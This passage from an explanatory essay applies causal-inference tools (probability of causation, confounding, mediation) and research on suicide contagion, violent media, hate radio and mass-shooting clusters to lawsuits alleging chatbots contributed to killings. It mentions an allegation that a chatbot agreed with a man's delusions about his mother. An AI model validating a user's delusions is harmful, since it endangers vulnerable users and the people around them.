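Timing can also hide a contribution. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (2004) describes two hypothetical pairs of twins, with one twin in each pair exposed. Both twins in one pair die during the study, the exposed twin first, and both twins in the other pair survive. The exposed and unexposed groups each have one death, so the risk ratio is 1 and there are no excess cases, even though exposure hastened the one death in the exposed group. A study of chatbots could similarly miss a chatbot's contribution to a killing that would otherwise have happened some months later. Whether that contribution should count depends on whether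 the question is why the person killed at all or why they killed when they did.

A company could fairly reply that the possibility of a PC above 50 per cent is not evidence that the PC is that high, and that a family with only a risk ratio of 1.25 has not shown that the chatbot probably caused the killing. But the company has not shown that the chatbot probably didn't cause it either. *Epidemiological evidence in law* (2015), a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, likewise concludes that when the risk ratio is below 2, epidemiology alone leaves the question open, though it may be more informative in combination with other evidence.

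### When the people exposed are different

All these calculations assume no confounding, and the doubled-risk rule can fail badly when that assumption is wrong. In the coffee example from the opening section, the risk ratio was about 2.3, which would put the PC at 0.57 or more. But deadlines explained the entire difference in risk, and a developing psychosis might likewise explain all of an association between chatbot use and killing.

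To remove the problem, Dawid and colleagues require both good data from other people and an assessor who knows enough about Ann that her decision to take aspirin is no further clue to how she would have fared. If she takes it only for her worst headaches, the decision is a clue for an onlooker who doesn't know how bad this headache was, though not for Ann herself. An expert who studies a killer's life afterwards is also an onlooker, and may be able to infer a good deal about the man's state from the fact that he was talking to a chatbot at four in the morning.

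Confounding can also hide a strong effect. In an example from Musio and Dawid, exposure raises the risk from 20 to 80 per cent in half the population and lowers it from 80 to 20 per cent in the other half. The people it harms are much more likely to be exposed. For 200 people, the numbers are as follows.

| | Exposed | Exposed, with outcome | Unexposed | Unexposed, with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
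| Exposure raises the risk | 80 | 64 | 20 | 4 |
| Exposure lowers the risk | 20 | 4 | 80 | 64 |
| Everyone | 100 | 68 | 100 | 68 |

Among the people whose risk the exposure raises, the PC is at least 1 − 20/80, or 0.75, so the exposure caused at least 48 of their 64 cases. Those 48 make up 0.71 of the 68 cases among all the exposed, so the correct range for the PC is 0.71 to 1. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would find a risk ratio of 1 and calculate a PC between 0 and 32/68, or 0.47. The two ranges don't overlap, and the exposure would look like an unlikely cause.

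This range applies to an exposed person whose subgroup is unknown. It is valid only if researchers recorded the subgroups in their data, nothing else within a subgroup affects both exposure and outcome, and the person resembles the people studied. If an expert could establish the person's subgroup, the lower bound would become 0.75 or 0, depending on the subgroup.

The mistaken upper bound could fall below 1 because the outcome in this example is common. If every risk were 10,000 times smaller, ignoring the subgroups would give a range of 0 to 1, while the correct range would still be 0.71 to 1. For a rare outcome such as killing, the mistake therefore wouldn't clear the chatbot, but it could hide strong evidence against it. This is speculation, but chatbots might make people with emerging delusions more dangerous and calm people who are merely lonely and angry. A study that combined the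 two groups might then find no effect.

Data on people who chose for themselves can sometimes supply evidence that a trial lacks. In an invented lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, 16 of every 1,000 patients given a drug in a trial die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. From the trial alone, the PC could be as low as 0.125. Outside the trial, 2,000 patients choose whether to take the drug. Of the 1,000 who take it, 2 die, and of the 1,000 who avoid it, 28 die. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 would have died if none had taken the drug, and all 28 are among those who avoided it. The two who took it and died would therefore have lived without it, so their PC is 1. This reasoning requires a randomised trial of the same population, though, and nobody could run one with killing as the outcome.

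### The step in between

A *mediator* is something that the exposure changes and that in turn changes the outcome. It is a complete mediator if the exposure affects the outcome only through it. Suppose aspirin works only by producing some change in the blood. The change occurs in 25 per cent of people who take aspirin and 2.5 per cent of those who don't. Of the people with the change, 90 per cent recover, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. The overall recovery rates are still 30 per cent with aspirin and 12 per cent without. The numbers come from *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2018), and Musio and Dawid use them too.

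Of 100 people who take aspirin, 25 have the change, and on average 22.5 of those recover. The other 75 don't have it, and on average 7.5 of them recover anyway. If aspirin works only through the change, it caused almost none of those 7.5 recoveries, so it caused at most about 22.5 of the 30 recoveries, or 0.75. The exact bound is 0.76, because aspirin might have blocked the change in a few people whom the change would have kept ill. Measuring the change in the trial, even without measuring it in Ann, narrows her range from 0.60–1 to 0.60–0.76.

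For this to work, the exposure must affect the outcome only through the mediator, and nothing may confound the step from exposure to mediator or the step from mediator to outcome. The people studied must also be like Ann. Dawid and colleagues admit that exposures with no other route to the outcome are "special and unusual".

In a chatbot case, the natural candidate for a mediator is a belief, such as a person's firm conviction that someone in particular is plotting against them. Suppose that 2 per cent of users and 1 per cent of non-users have such a conviction, and that 103 of every 100,000 people who have it kill someone, compared with 3 of every 100,000 who don't. These figures, also invented, give the same overall rates as before, 5 and 4 per 100,000. About three of the five killings among users are by people without the conviction, and a chatbot that leads to killings only by producing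 the conviction can have caused hardly any of those. The range for the PC therefore shrinks from 0.20–1 to 0.20–0.42, whereas counts of killings alone could never have lowered the upper bound.

Evidence about the man would change the range again. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, show that if the mediator is known in his case, the PC is the probability that the exposure caused the mediator multiplied by the probability that the mediator caused the outcome. If he had no such conviction, his PC is at most about 0.01. If he did, the chance that the chatbot caused the conviction is at least 0.5 and the chance that the conviction caused the killing is at least 0.97, so his PC is between 0.49 and 1.

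The same paper shows that this imbalance is general. A missing link can lower the PC to 0, but finding every link usually can't raise it to 1. In one example, a medicine raises the proportion of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds, so a healthy child who took it has a PC between 0.5 and 1. If researchers could observe an endless chain of similar intermediate steps in her case and found each one as expected, the lower bound would rise only to 0.58.

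Some links in a causal chain are more informative than others. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio imagine a row of 121 dominoes in which each fall makes the next almost certain. Someone knocked over the first, and the last is down. The probability that the first fall caused the last is at least 0.461. Finding the second domino down raises that minimum only to 0.463, because its fall was already expected, but finding the middle one down raises it to 0.501. By analogy, evidence of what a man believed halfway through his months with a chatbot may be more useful than proof that he read its first reply.

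Real beliefs would fit the role of mediator much less neatly. A chatbot might also give a man information or discourage him from seeking help, in which case the upper bound of 0.42 would no longer hold. An illness could cause both the conviction and the violence. Convictions also vary in strength, and researchers would have to measure them in a great many people, almost none of whom will ever hurt anyone.

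The multiplication is still useful without those measurements. If Owen was already certain of Reed's plot before the conversations began, and never doubted it afterward, the first of the two probabilities is zero. The PC is then also zero, unless the chatbot affected him in some other way.

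## What suicide-contagion studies can show

A probability of causation is only as accurate as the risk ratio used to calculate it, and confounding can distort that ratio. Suicide researchers can partly avoid this problem by counting the suicides in a whole country before and after a story that almost anyone could have seen, rather than comparing people who read about suicides with people who don't. The number of people who are ill doesn't jump in the week a newspaper prints a story, so a sudden rise in suicides needs another explanation.

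These studies cover newspapers and television, and people who harmed themselves rather than others. Both differences limit what we can learn from them about chatbots and killings, but the studies do test whether words can lead to deaths at all.

### Front pages and monthly totals

In 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that imitation has no effect on national suicide rates. He accepted that suggestion might hasten some suicides, but thought those people would have killed themselves anyway. Chatbot companies now make a similar argument, that users who killed someone would have done so without the chatbot.

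In *The influence of suggestion on suicide*, Phillips (1974) tested whether suicides increased after the *New York Times* reported a suicide on its front page, using cases from 1947 to 1967. One case was Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan leader who killed himself at the start of November 1965, after newspapers revealed his Jewish background. There were 1,710 suicides in the United States that month, compared with 1,639 in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966. The average of those two Novembers is 1,652, so there were 58 more suicides than expected. Comparing the same month in different years accounts for seasonal changes, and averaging the years before and after accounts for a steady rise or fall.

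Chance could easily produce an excess of 58 in a total of that size. But suicides rose after 26 of the 33 stories Phillips could test, which would happen less than one time in a thousand if rises and falls were equally likely. He called the increase the *Werther effect*, after Goethe's 1774 novel, because readers had supposedly copied its hero's suicide.

Phillips then checked other explanations. Suicide totals weren't high in the month before a story appeared, as they should have been if the stories had come during waves that had already begun. When a story appeared in the first half of a month, 98 per cent of the excess suicides in that month and the next came in the first month, compared with only 47 per cent when it appeared later. The rise was also larger when a story spent more days on the front page of the *New York Daily News*. Grief didn't seem to explain the rise either, since suicides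 went up after the deaths of only five out of eight presidents, about what one would expect by chance.

He also rejected Durkheim's idea that publicity only hastens deaths. Monthly totals can in principle test this, because if a story brings some deaths forward by a few weeks, the following months should have correspondingly fewer. But if it brings them forward by several years, the shortfall would be spread too thinly to detect.

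### Thirteen per cent, and thirty

Most researchers now use an *interrupted time series*. They fit a statistical model to the trend and seasonal pattern of suicides, then estimate how far the totals after a story depart from that pattern. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies that used this method or a simpler before-and-after comparison. Its main results come from the 20 with a lower risk of bias.

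Across 14 studies, which typically followed the totals for about four weeks, total suicides were 13 per cent higher after reports of a celebrity's suicide (ratio 1.13, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.18). When the reports named the method, suicides by that method were 30 per cent higher across 11 studies (ratio 1.30, interval 1.18 to 1.44). Five studies of suicide reporting in general found practically no change in suicides with each additional article.

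The 13 per cent is an average of very different results, and it may be too high. Studies with weak findings seemed to be missing from the literature, perhaps because they were never published. Three of the 14 studies were about the actor Robin Williams's death in 2014, and the figure falls to 10 per cent if the best of these is kept and the other two are left out.

Williams's death also produced an exception, in England and Wales. Researchers in the United States, Canada and Australia each found a rise in suicides of about 10 per cent over the next five months. Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, expected 1,949 suicides over the same period and counted 2,051, a difference of 5 per cent that could be due to chance. They suggest that Williams may have been less popular in Britain, or that British support services may have helped, but they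 call these explanations speculative. The result is also consistent with an effect roughly half as large as elsewhere.

### Why a match of method is stronger evidence

Many things can raise the total number of suicides in a month, including a run of redundancies or an unusually bad spring. A rise in suicides by one method, just after the news has described that method, is much harder to explain without the news, because a confounder would have to increase the use of that same method at the same time. The 30 per cent rise is therefore better evidence of influence than the 13 per cent rise, even apart from its size.

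A match in method between a publicized suicide and later ones doesn't by itself show that the publicity caused any additional deaths, because people who were going to kill themselves anyway might have only changed their method. Mohiyeddini draws the same distinction for killings, between a story that causes violence and one that shapes its form.

The two figures together help to distinguish additional suicides from changes of method. Suppose a country expects 1,000 suicides in a month, 300 of them by the method in the report. A 30 per cent rise in suicides by that method means 90 more deaths. If all 90 people had switched from other methods, the total would still be 1,000. But a 13 per cent rise in the total means 130 more deaths, including 40 more by other methods, and changes of method can't explain that pattern. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from partly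 different sets of studies.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

The evidence on fiction is much less certain. On 31 March 2017 Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenage girl who kills herself and leaves tapes for the people she blames. In *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) examined American suicides month by month from 2013 to 2017. They found that the rate among 10- to 17-year-olds rose by 28.9 per cent in April 2017, to its highest level in the five years. They estimated that there were 195 more suicides in this age group from April to December 2017 than their forecast predicted.

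Suicides did not rise significantly in older age groups. The researchers also checked homicides, because an event that disturbed young people's lives more generally might have raised both, and found no significant rise. But they had expected girls to be affected most, because the main character is a girl, and only boys showed a significant rise, of 35 per cent. The rate in March was also above the forecast, although the series was available only on the last day of that month.

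Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues used a longer run of American data in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (2019) and included people up to the age of 19. They too found a rise only among the young, but it occurred in both sexes and was 21.7 per cent among females, according to their abstract. An editorial published alongside the study said that definitive causal conclusions were impossible but called the evidence "compelling", according to Audacy's *Suicide uptick occurred among teens and tweens following '13 Reasons Why'*. Netflix replied that it was hard to establish causation from such figures and that some of the spikes among girls had come before the series, according to AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019).

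*Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (Romer, 2020) used the same monthly figures as Bridge and colleagues and also found that suicides among boys rose in April. But the rise was no larger than the one in March, and Romer found no increase over the three months following the release. Suicides among girls rose slightly in April, by an amount that chance could explain.

The two sides disagree about the later months because they modelled the trend differently. Bridge and colleagues calculated their 195 excess deaths by forecasting from the months up to February 2017. Their method assumes that a trend continues in a straight line, and Romer says it predicted almost no increase during 2017. Yet suicide among American males aged 15 to 19 had been rising since 2008, and it rose by 20 per cent between 2016 and 2017, which he thought was too much for one television series to explain.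 He therefore let the trend for boys curve upward, and the excess in the later months disappeared.

Romer's choice has a weakness too, because he fitted his curve to all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the series did raise suicides until December, those deaths would have bent the curve upward, and he would have counted some of the effect as trend. With a straight forecast, the opposite error is possible, because a steepening trend can look like an effect. Researchers can't tell from one country's monthly totals which error occurred.

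Both analyses found a rise in suicides among boys in April, but suicides were also high in March, which weakens the case for contagion. In their reply, *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge and colleagues pointed out that Netflix was already showing trailers aimed at young people in March. They had also run their original analysis with March counted as before the release, counted as after it, and left out, and the results were similar. But none of those analyses explains why March was high.

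Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, answered that the trailers would have to have been as harmful as the series. He noted that discussion of the series on Twitter did not rise sharply until April, and that another study found no noticeable increase in internet searches about suicide before the release. Bridge and colleagues also objected that he had not accounted for seasonal variation. He replied that he saw no seasonal cycle after removing the trend, and that ignoring a spring peak would have made an April effect easier to find.

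Romer's argument about March is stronger. A trailer seems unlikely to have had the same effect as 13 hours of television, and an unknown cause that raised suicides in March could have kept raising them in April. The series could still have done harm, because the increases in the two months could have had different causes. Romer suggested that weekly figures might distinguish those causes.

The data on suicide methods don't strengthen the case that the series caused deaths either. The 2019 study found a particularly large rise, of 26.9 per cent, in suicides by one method, but the series showed a different one. Bridge and colleagues didn't test for a rise in the method shown because there were too few such deaths for a reliable estimate. They hadn't predicted the rise among boys. They later pointed out that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, but an explanation found afterwards is weaker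 evidence than a successful prediction. The series may well have contributed to some deaths, but the figure of 195 is not a count of deaths it caused, and the evidence is clearly weaker than it is for news of celebrity suicides.

### Other stories, and stories of coping

*Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) estimated that suicides in a story's target audience rise by 18 per cent. But that figure comes from just two studies, one American and one Canadian, of the same series, *13 Reasons Why*. Members of the review team had led both studies. Of four older studies with more serious flaws, only one found an association.

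A German television series about a student's suicide was broadcast in 1981 and again in 1982. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reports that suicides by the method shown increased after the first broadcast and that the repeat had the same effect. An unrelated event is less likely to coincide with two broadcasts than with one. However, the 2021 review rated the study of the series as poor, and faulted the older studies for problems such as not allowing for long-term trends.

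Another test is whether suicides fall when coverage is reduced. In mid-1987, campaigners in Austria persuaded newspapers to change how they covered one kind of suicide in Vienna. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review of prevention research, reports that suicides and attempts of that kind fell from 19 in the first half of the year to 3 in the second, and stayed low for years. A drop that large is hard to attribute to chance, though other things in the city may also have changed.

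Some stories may prevent suicides. Researchers call this the *Papageno effect*, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is close to suicide until three boys talk him out of it. In *Is the narrative the message?*, Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) sorted 6,367 articles from the Toronto media between 2011 and 2014. They classed 2,882 as potentially harmful because these described either a celebrity's suicide or someone else's suicide and the method used. Another 355 described no suicidal act and offered hope, a way of getting help, or something similar. In the four weeks after publication, suicides in the city tended to rise or level off following the potentially harmful articles and to fall following the hopeful ones. They barely changed after the rest.

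The evidence that some stories prevent suicides is weaker than the number of articles suggests. Many articles appeared in the same week, and the researchers treated each one as a separate event, so they counted the same deaths several times. The direction of cause is also uncertain. If editors print advice on getting help after an especially bad week, suicides will probably fall in the next few weeks whatever the articles contain. Still, it would be odd if stories could only do harm, and any protective effect would be a reason not to assume "no prevention" when calculating a probability of causation.

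### Did the people who died see the story?

The main objection to all these studies is that they rarely establish whether the people who died had seen the story. National totals show that more people died after it appeared, but concluding that those particular people died because they had seen it would be an *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member.

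Suppose that a report of a celebrity's suicide causes a country's suicides to rise from 1,000 to 1,130 in a month, that a quarter of the population saw the report, and that it affected nobody else. Suppose also that the people who saw it otherwise had the same risk as everyone else. Without the report, we would have expected 250 suicides among them, but there were 380, a risk ratio of 1.52. The probability of causation (PC) for each of those 380 deaths is at least 130/380, or 0.34. For each of the 750 people who died without seeing the report, it is zero. If nobody knows whether a particular person who died saw the report, the PC is between 130/1,130 and 380/1,130, or roughly 0.12 to 0.34.

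Whether someone saw the report therefore matters a great deal, but the studies lack this information. Bridge and colleagues note that they didn't know who had watched the series, how much viewers had watched in one sitting, or whether they had discussed it with friends. Exposure may not even be a yes-or-no matter, since a teenager who never saw an episode could have heard all about the series at school.

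A few researchers have asked people directly what influenced them. After an episode of the British hospital drama *Casualty* showed a character's self-harm, hospitals saw 17 per cent more patients with the same kind of self-harm in the following week. Domaradzki reports that 20 per cent of patients said the programme had influenced their decision. Such answers provide evidence about individuals, which national totals cannot, but people don't always know why they did something, and researchers can't ask those who died.

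Knowing who was exposed also brings back the problem of self-selection, which national totals avoid because they don't separate viewers from non-viewers. Romer describes a survey he helped to conduct about the second season of *13 Reasons Why*. Vulnerable viewers who watched the whole season were less suicidal afterwards than people who hadn't watched, while those who stopped partway seemed to do worse. The episodes may have helped the first group and harmed the second, or people who were already getting worse may have been more likely to stop watching.

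### From a broadcast to a conversation

A famous person's death reaches most of a country within a day or two. Chatbots spread over several years, and people start using them at different times, so a before-and-after comparison would depend almost entirely on guessing how violence would have changed without them. That is the kind of guess that divided Bridge and Romer, and they only had to make it for nine months. (New versions of a chatbot do have release dates, which may help.)

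Everyone who watches an episode also sees the same episode, but two people who use the same chatbot may have completely different conversations. The chatbot may spend the night confirming one person's suspicions and tell the other to ring his sister. If the first conversation makes violence more likely and the second makes it less likely, the national total might not change. Suicide researchers have the same difficulty with news reports, which they found harmful only after separating celebrity deaths from all others. The months before chatbots existed could also supply only one of the comparison conditions, the one with no chatbot.

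Changing the outcome from suicide to homicide causes more trouble. Bridge and colleagues used homicides as a check, and their figures included about 1,300 victims aged 10 to 64 in an average month before the Netflix release. Even with no trend or seasonal variation, chance would typically move a total of that size by about 36 either way. If chatbots led to five more killings a month, or 60 a year, the increase would not be noticeable in the national total. Failing to find a rise would therefore be very weak evidence in a company's favour.

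Homicide statistics of this kind also lack the killer's age and sex, because death records give those details for the victim. The killer is the person who might have been talking to a chatbot. In a suicide, the person who died is the one who might have seen the story, so researchers can check whether the rise is among teenagers, or among men of the celebrity's age.

There is also less reason to expect the same process. Researchers usually attribute the Werther effect to people identifying with the person who died, coming to see suicide as a normal response to trouble, or learning of a method. The Adams estate instead alleges that a chatbot agreed with a man's delusions about his mother, so he may have had no violent act to imitate. Studies of mass shootings that follow well-publicised ones examine a more similar outcome, but they too are about imitation.

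A chatbot company's records show who was exposed, when, and to exactly which words, information that researchers studying newspapers could not get. With those records and the names of people who went on to kill, researchers could link exposure to violence in individuals, which would largely remove the ecological problem. But confounding would return, because people choose when to open a chatbot and what to tell it.

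Research on celebrity suicides makes a good case for general causation. The timing of the rises in suicide, their greater size after more publicity and the match of method are difficult to explain unless news reports lead to some suicides that would not have happened when they did. That is enough to reject any claim that words can't contribute to a death because the final act was the person's own. Showing that a chatbot's replies can lead someone to kill another person would require separate evidence.

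A better study of the same design still couldn't establish the cause of any one death. Even if the news about Burros caused all 58 additional suicides in November 1965, Phillips's figures don't show which of the 1,710 people who died by suicide that month were the additional 58, or whether any of them had read the news.

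## What research on violent media and propaganda can show

Researchers have separately studied whether games, films, broadcasts and social media can lead people to harm others rather than themselves. The outcomes they measure range from punishing another child in a laboratory to taking part in a genocide. They can assign people to an exposure at random only when the possible harm is mild, so the best-controlled experiments are about the least serious aggression. Evidence about real violence depends on chance differences in when and where people were exposed.

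### Punishments, school fights and video games

In a typical laboratory study, "aggression" means a safe act that the experimenter allows. An article from the Catholic Health Association describes an experiment in which children were randomly assigned to play a violent or a nonviolent game and could then punish another child. The violent game was cartoonish and bloodless, but those who had played it tried to give 47 per cent more high-intensity punishments. Random assignment rules out confounding, so the game probably changed how these children behaved for a few minutes. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) suspected that most such effects are *priming*, in which a game briefly brings aggressive ideas to mind. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, they tested people before and after a long period of violent play and found no significant increase in aggression.

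In longitudinal studies, researchers follow the same young people for months or years and usually ask about fights. These studies get closer to real violence, but they lack the random assignment of an experiment because children choose their own games. Researchers try to compensate by adjusting for how aggressive each child was at the start.

According to *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, Craig Anderson and colleagues pooled studies of violent video games in 2010 and concluded that the games are a causal risk factor for aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings. Critics replied that many of the studies measured hostile thoughts or language, which matter much less than hitting someone. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) responded in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* by counting only physical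 aggression, using 24 longitudinal studies with more than 17,000 participants. Someone whose violent play was one standard deviation above average later scored 0.106 standard deviations higher on aggression, or 0.078 after allowing for all the other factors the studies recorded.

In *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) combined 28 samples totalling about 21,000 participants and found an effect size of 0.059. For the ten samples from studies that followed at least three of six good practices, such as using a standard measure of aggression, the effect size was 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero.

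All these numbers are small. If play and aggression both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.078 means that about 525 of every 1,000 heavier players are in the more aggressive half of the population, compared with 475 of every 1,000 lighter players. With a correlation of 0.012, the figures would be 504 and 496.

Researchers who believe in the effect argue that if it is small, some studies will miss it, so a few null results don't count for much. Some add that small effects may build up over years of play. Drummond and colleagues reply that flaws in a study can easily produce a correlation of this size, for instance when the same child reports both the playing and the fighting. They announced in advance that they would treat any correlation below 0.10 as too small to support a meaningful relationship. That cut-off is hard to defend as more than a convention, since one of their reviewers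 wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2. It also can't show whether an effect is real.

The comparison of better and worse studies is a stronger argument. The effect was smaller in studies that measured more carefully. If games made children more aggressive, it should have been larger in those studies, because careless measurement normally blurs a real effect. The effect was also slightly weaker in studies with longer follow-up, though it should have been stronger if it built up over time.

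Prescott and colleagues found no significant effect among Hispanic participants. James Sargent, one of Prescott's colleagues on the study, said in Dartmouth's *Children's Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018) that the field's most notable critic had worked mainly with Hispanic samples, which he seemed to offer as an explanation for the null results. Drummond and colleagues pointed out that most of the studies of Latino children came from Laredo, Texas, and used especially well-validated measures. The Dartmouth article instead gives a possible cultural explanation, contrasting empathy for victims in Hispanic and Eastern cultures with "rugged individualism" in Western ones. The difference between ethnic groups may not need explaining, because it was small enough to be due to chance in the data that Drummond and colleagues pooled.

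A small average effect can still matter when the outcome is rare. Suppose that aggression follows a bell curve and that only people four standard deviations above the average, about 3.2 in every 100,000, commit serious violence. Moving everyone up by 0.078 standard deviations would raise that to about 4.4 in 100,000, a risk ratio of nearly 1.4. But this calculation assumes that killing is the far end of the same scale as school fights, and no study of games has tested that.

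### Fewer assaults when a violent film is showing

Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, studied real assaults, using the release of blockbuster films in the United States from 1995 to 2004 as a natural experiment. The number of people watching violence in cinemas rose and fell sharply from week to week because some weekends had a popular violent film and others didn't.

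Assaults fell on days with large audiences for violent films, whereas they should have risen if the laboratory results carried over directly. Each additional million viewers was associated with a 1.1 to 1.3 per cent drop in violent crime between 6 p.m. and midnight, and crime stayed lower after the films had ended. Dahl and DellaVigna estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

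Their explanation is that violent films attract people prone to violence and keep them away from riskier evenings. While they are in the cinema they can't start a fight in a bar, and they leave sober. The researchers also found indirect evidence that violence on screen does make viewers more violent, as in laboratory experiments, but this effect was smaller than the effect of keeping them away from riskier evenings.

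The two effects come from different comparisons. In an invented example, 1,000 young men would commit ten assaults after an evening in bars, three after a violent film and two after a gentle one. The violent film prevents seven assaults if the men would otherwise have gone to bars, but causes one if they would otherwise have watched the gentle film. Similarly, a man who talks to a chatbot until two in the morning isn't out drinking, so the conversation might make him less likely to be violent that night, even if different replies would have left him less angry.

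The main threat to the estimate is that studios choose their release dates, so the comparison is valid only if nothing else that affects assaults tends to change on the same weekends, after adjusting for factors such as the season. The national average may also hide local differences. *Advertising, Movies and Crime* describes a similar analysis of separate local markets, in which violent films were associated with more violent crime in some places, less in others, and no significant change in the rest.

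This design also can't detect slow effects. Dahl and DellaVigna found no sign of an increase in assaults in the three weeks after a film, but they say they can't estimate long-run effects. If years of violent films made viewers slightly more violent, the additional assaults would be spread over every weekend, including weekends when no violent film was showing. Violent films could therefore increase assaults in the long run even though they reduce them in the short run. A chatbot could have the same pattern of effects if agreeing with someone calmed him each night but left him more certain of his grievance after six months.

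### Facebook outages and attacks on refugees

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied anti-refugee Facebook posts in Germany, which, unlike blockbuster films, were hostile to a particular real group. When anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook increased, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar towns with lighter use.

That pattern could arise even if posts didn't cause attacks, because the same news story might provoke both, especially in certain towns. To test this, Müller and Schwarz looked at periods when Facebook or the internet failed. News continued during the outages, so if it alone were responsible, the pattern should have persisted. They found that the outages "fully undo" the correlation. The effect was also weaker when other news distracted people, and there was no effect for posts unrelated to refugees.

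The main weakness is that an outage stops people from arranging to meet as well as from seeing the posts, so the results can't separate persuasion from coordination. A quiet period during an outage also doesn't prove that the outage prevented an attack, because the attackers may only have waited until the following week.

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022), a later study, comes closer to testing the effect of content. Germany's NetzDG law pressured social media companies to remove illegal hateful posts. After the law took effect, attacks on refugees declined in towns with more far-right Facebook users, relative to other towns. People there could still use Facebook to organise, but what they read on it had changed. Any other change that affected those towns at the same time could bias the result.

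For the chatbot cases, the law is a more useful comparison than the outages, which can only show what happens when people have no service. A family that says a chatbot should have argued with a user's delusions is asking what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

The most serious violence in this literature is the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, during which the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages that couldn't, and used prosecutions to measure how many people took part in the violence. Hills block radio signals, so one village might have good reception while a similar one nearby had none. In an earlier draft, Yanagizawa (2009) called this variation "arguably exogenous", meaning that whatever determined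 reception probably had no other connection with the killing.

Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 per cent of the total, to the broadcasts. Both organised militias and ordinary civilians took part in greater numbers where the station could be heard. For militia violence, the indirect effect on neighbouring villages was larger than the direct effect on villages with reception.

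Through these spillovers, RTLM may have led people who never heard it to take part. A man might have joined a militia because men from the next village had heard the station. Treating his village as unexposed would then make the station's effect look smaller than it was.

Critics of the study object that researchers can't be sure radio reception is a good stand-in for exposure unless they know who owned radios and what people listened to. This objection doesn't by itself refute the estimate. If hills distributed reception almost at random, then villages with a signal had more perpetrators because of it, even if only some residents were listening. But if hardly anyone listened, the effect on each listener would have to be implausibly large, and the hills would more likely have influenced the violence in some other way, such as by making some villages harder for militias to reach. Prosecutions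 are also an imperfect count of perpetrators, since courts may have pursued suspects more thoroughly in some places than others.

Even if the 10 per cent is accurate, it doesn't apply to a man alone with a chatbot. RTLM's listeners lived among armed groups, in a state that sponsored the killing, and anyone persuaded by a broadcast could join neighbours who were already taking part. The station may also have told listeners what everyone else was about to do, which a chatbot can't do in a private conversation. A man convinced by a chatbot that his mother is plotting against him has no militia to join, and friends or relatives might talk him out of it. But he needs no help to attack someone he lives with, and no one will contradict him if he has kept his belief to himself.

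### Do mass shootings lead to more mass shootings?

Mass shooters usually act alone, so they are a closer match for the chatbot cases. In 2019 a gunman killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, and a day later another killed nine in Dayton, Ohio. The Trace (2023) notes that the two attacks didn't appear to be directly linked. Random events sometimes happen close together, so the question is whether mass shootings do so more often than chance would predict.

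Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, tested this with a model much like those that seismologists use for aftershocks. It assumes that each killing temporarily makes another more likely:

Expected killings today = baseline + N × (sum, over all earlier killings, of the share of each one's influence that falls today)

N is the average number of new killings that one killing triggers. Of the killings triggered by one that happened d days ago, the share that falls today is e^(−(d−1)/T) − e^(−d/T), so its influence fades exponentially, and more slowly when T is larger. The baseline follows the long-term trend so that a gradual rise in killings isn't mistaken for contagion.

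Towers and colleagues studied 176 American mass killings with firearms from 2006 to 2013. They estimated that each one led to an average of 0.30 more (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56), after an average delay of about 13 days (4 to 47). On these estimates, each mass killing leads to 0.19 more within 13 days and 0.11 later, and about three in ten result from an earlier one. They found a similar pattern in school shootings. They found no significant contagion among shootings in which at least three people were hit but no more than three were killed, possibly because these get less publicity.

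Lankford and Tomek, in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, used the same data and found no evidence of short-term contagion. They compared the real dates with 500 sets of random ones, looking in particular at how many killings came within 14 days of the one before. Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018), in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, replied that this test was very unlikely to detect contagion even if it existed. Mass killings are so frequent that 69 per cent would fall within 14 days of another by chance, compared with 71 per cent under the contagion model. The two models differ mainly in the first few days, when contagion predicts a cluster of killings, and the real data showed such a cluster.

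Lankford and Tomek might have missed contagion for the reasons given in the reply, but a cluster can have other causes. A tense election or a heatwave could make several angry people more likely to attack in the same week, even if none of them has heard of the others. King and Jacobson (2017), in *Random Acts of Violence?*, examined 323 mass killings up to October 2016 and found that within a single type, such as family killings or public killings, the timing looked random. Another killing of that type was equally likely however long it had been since the last one.

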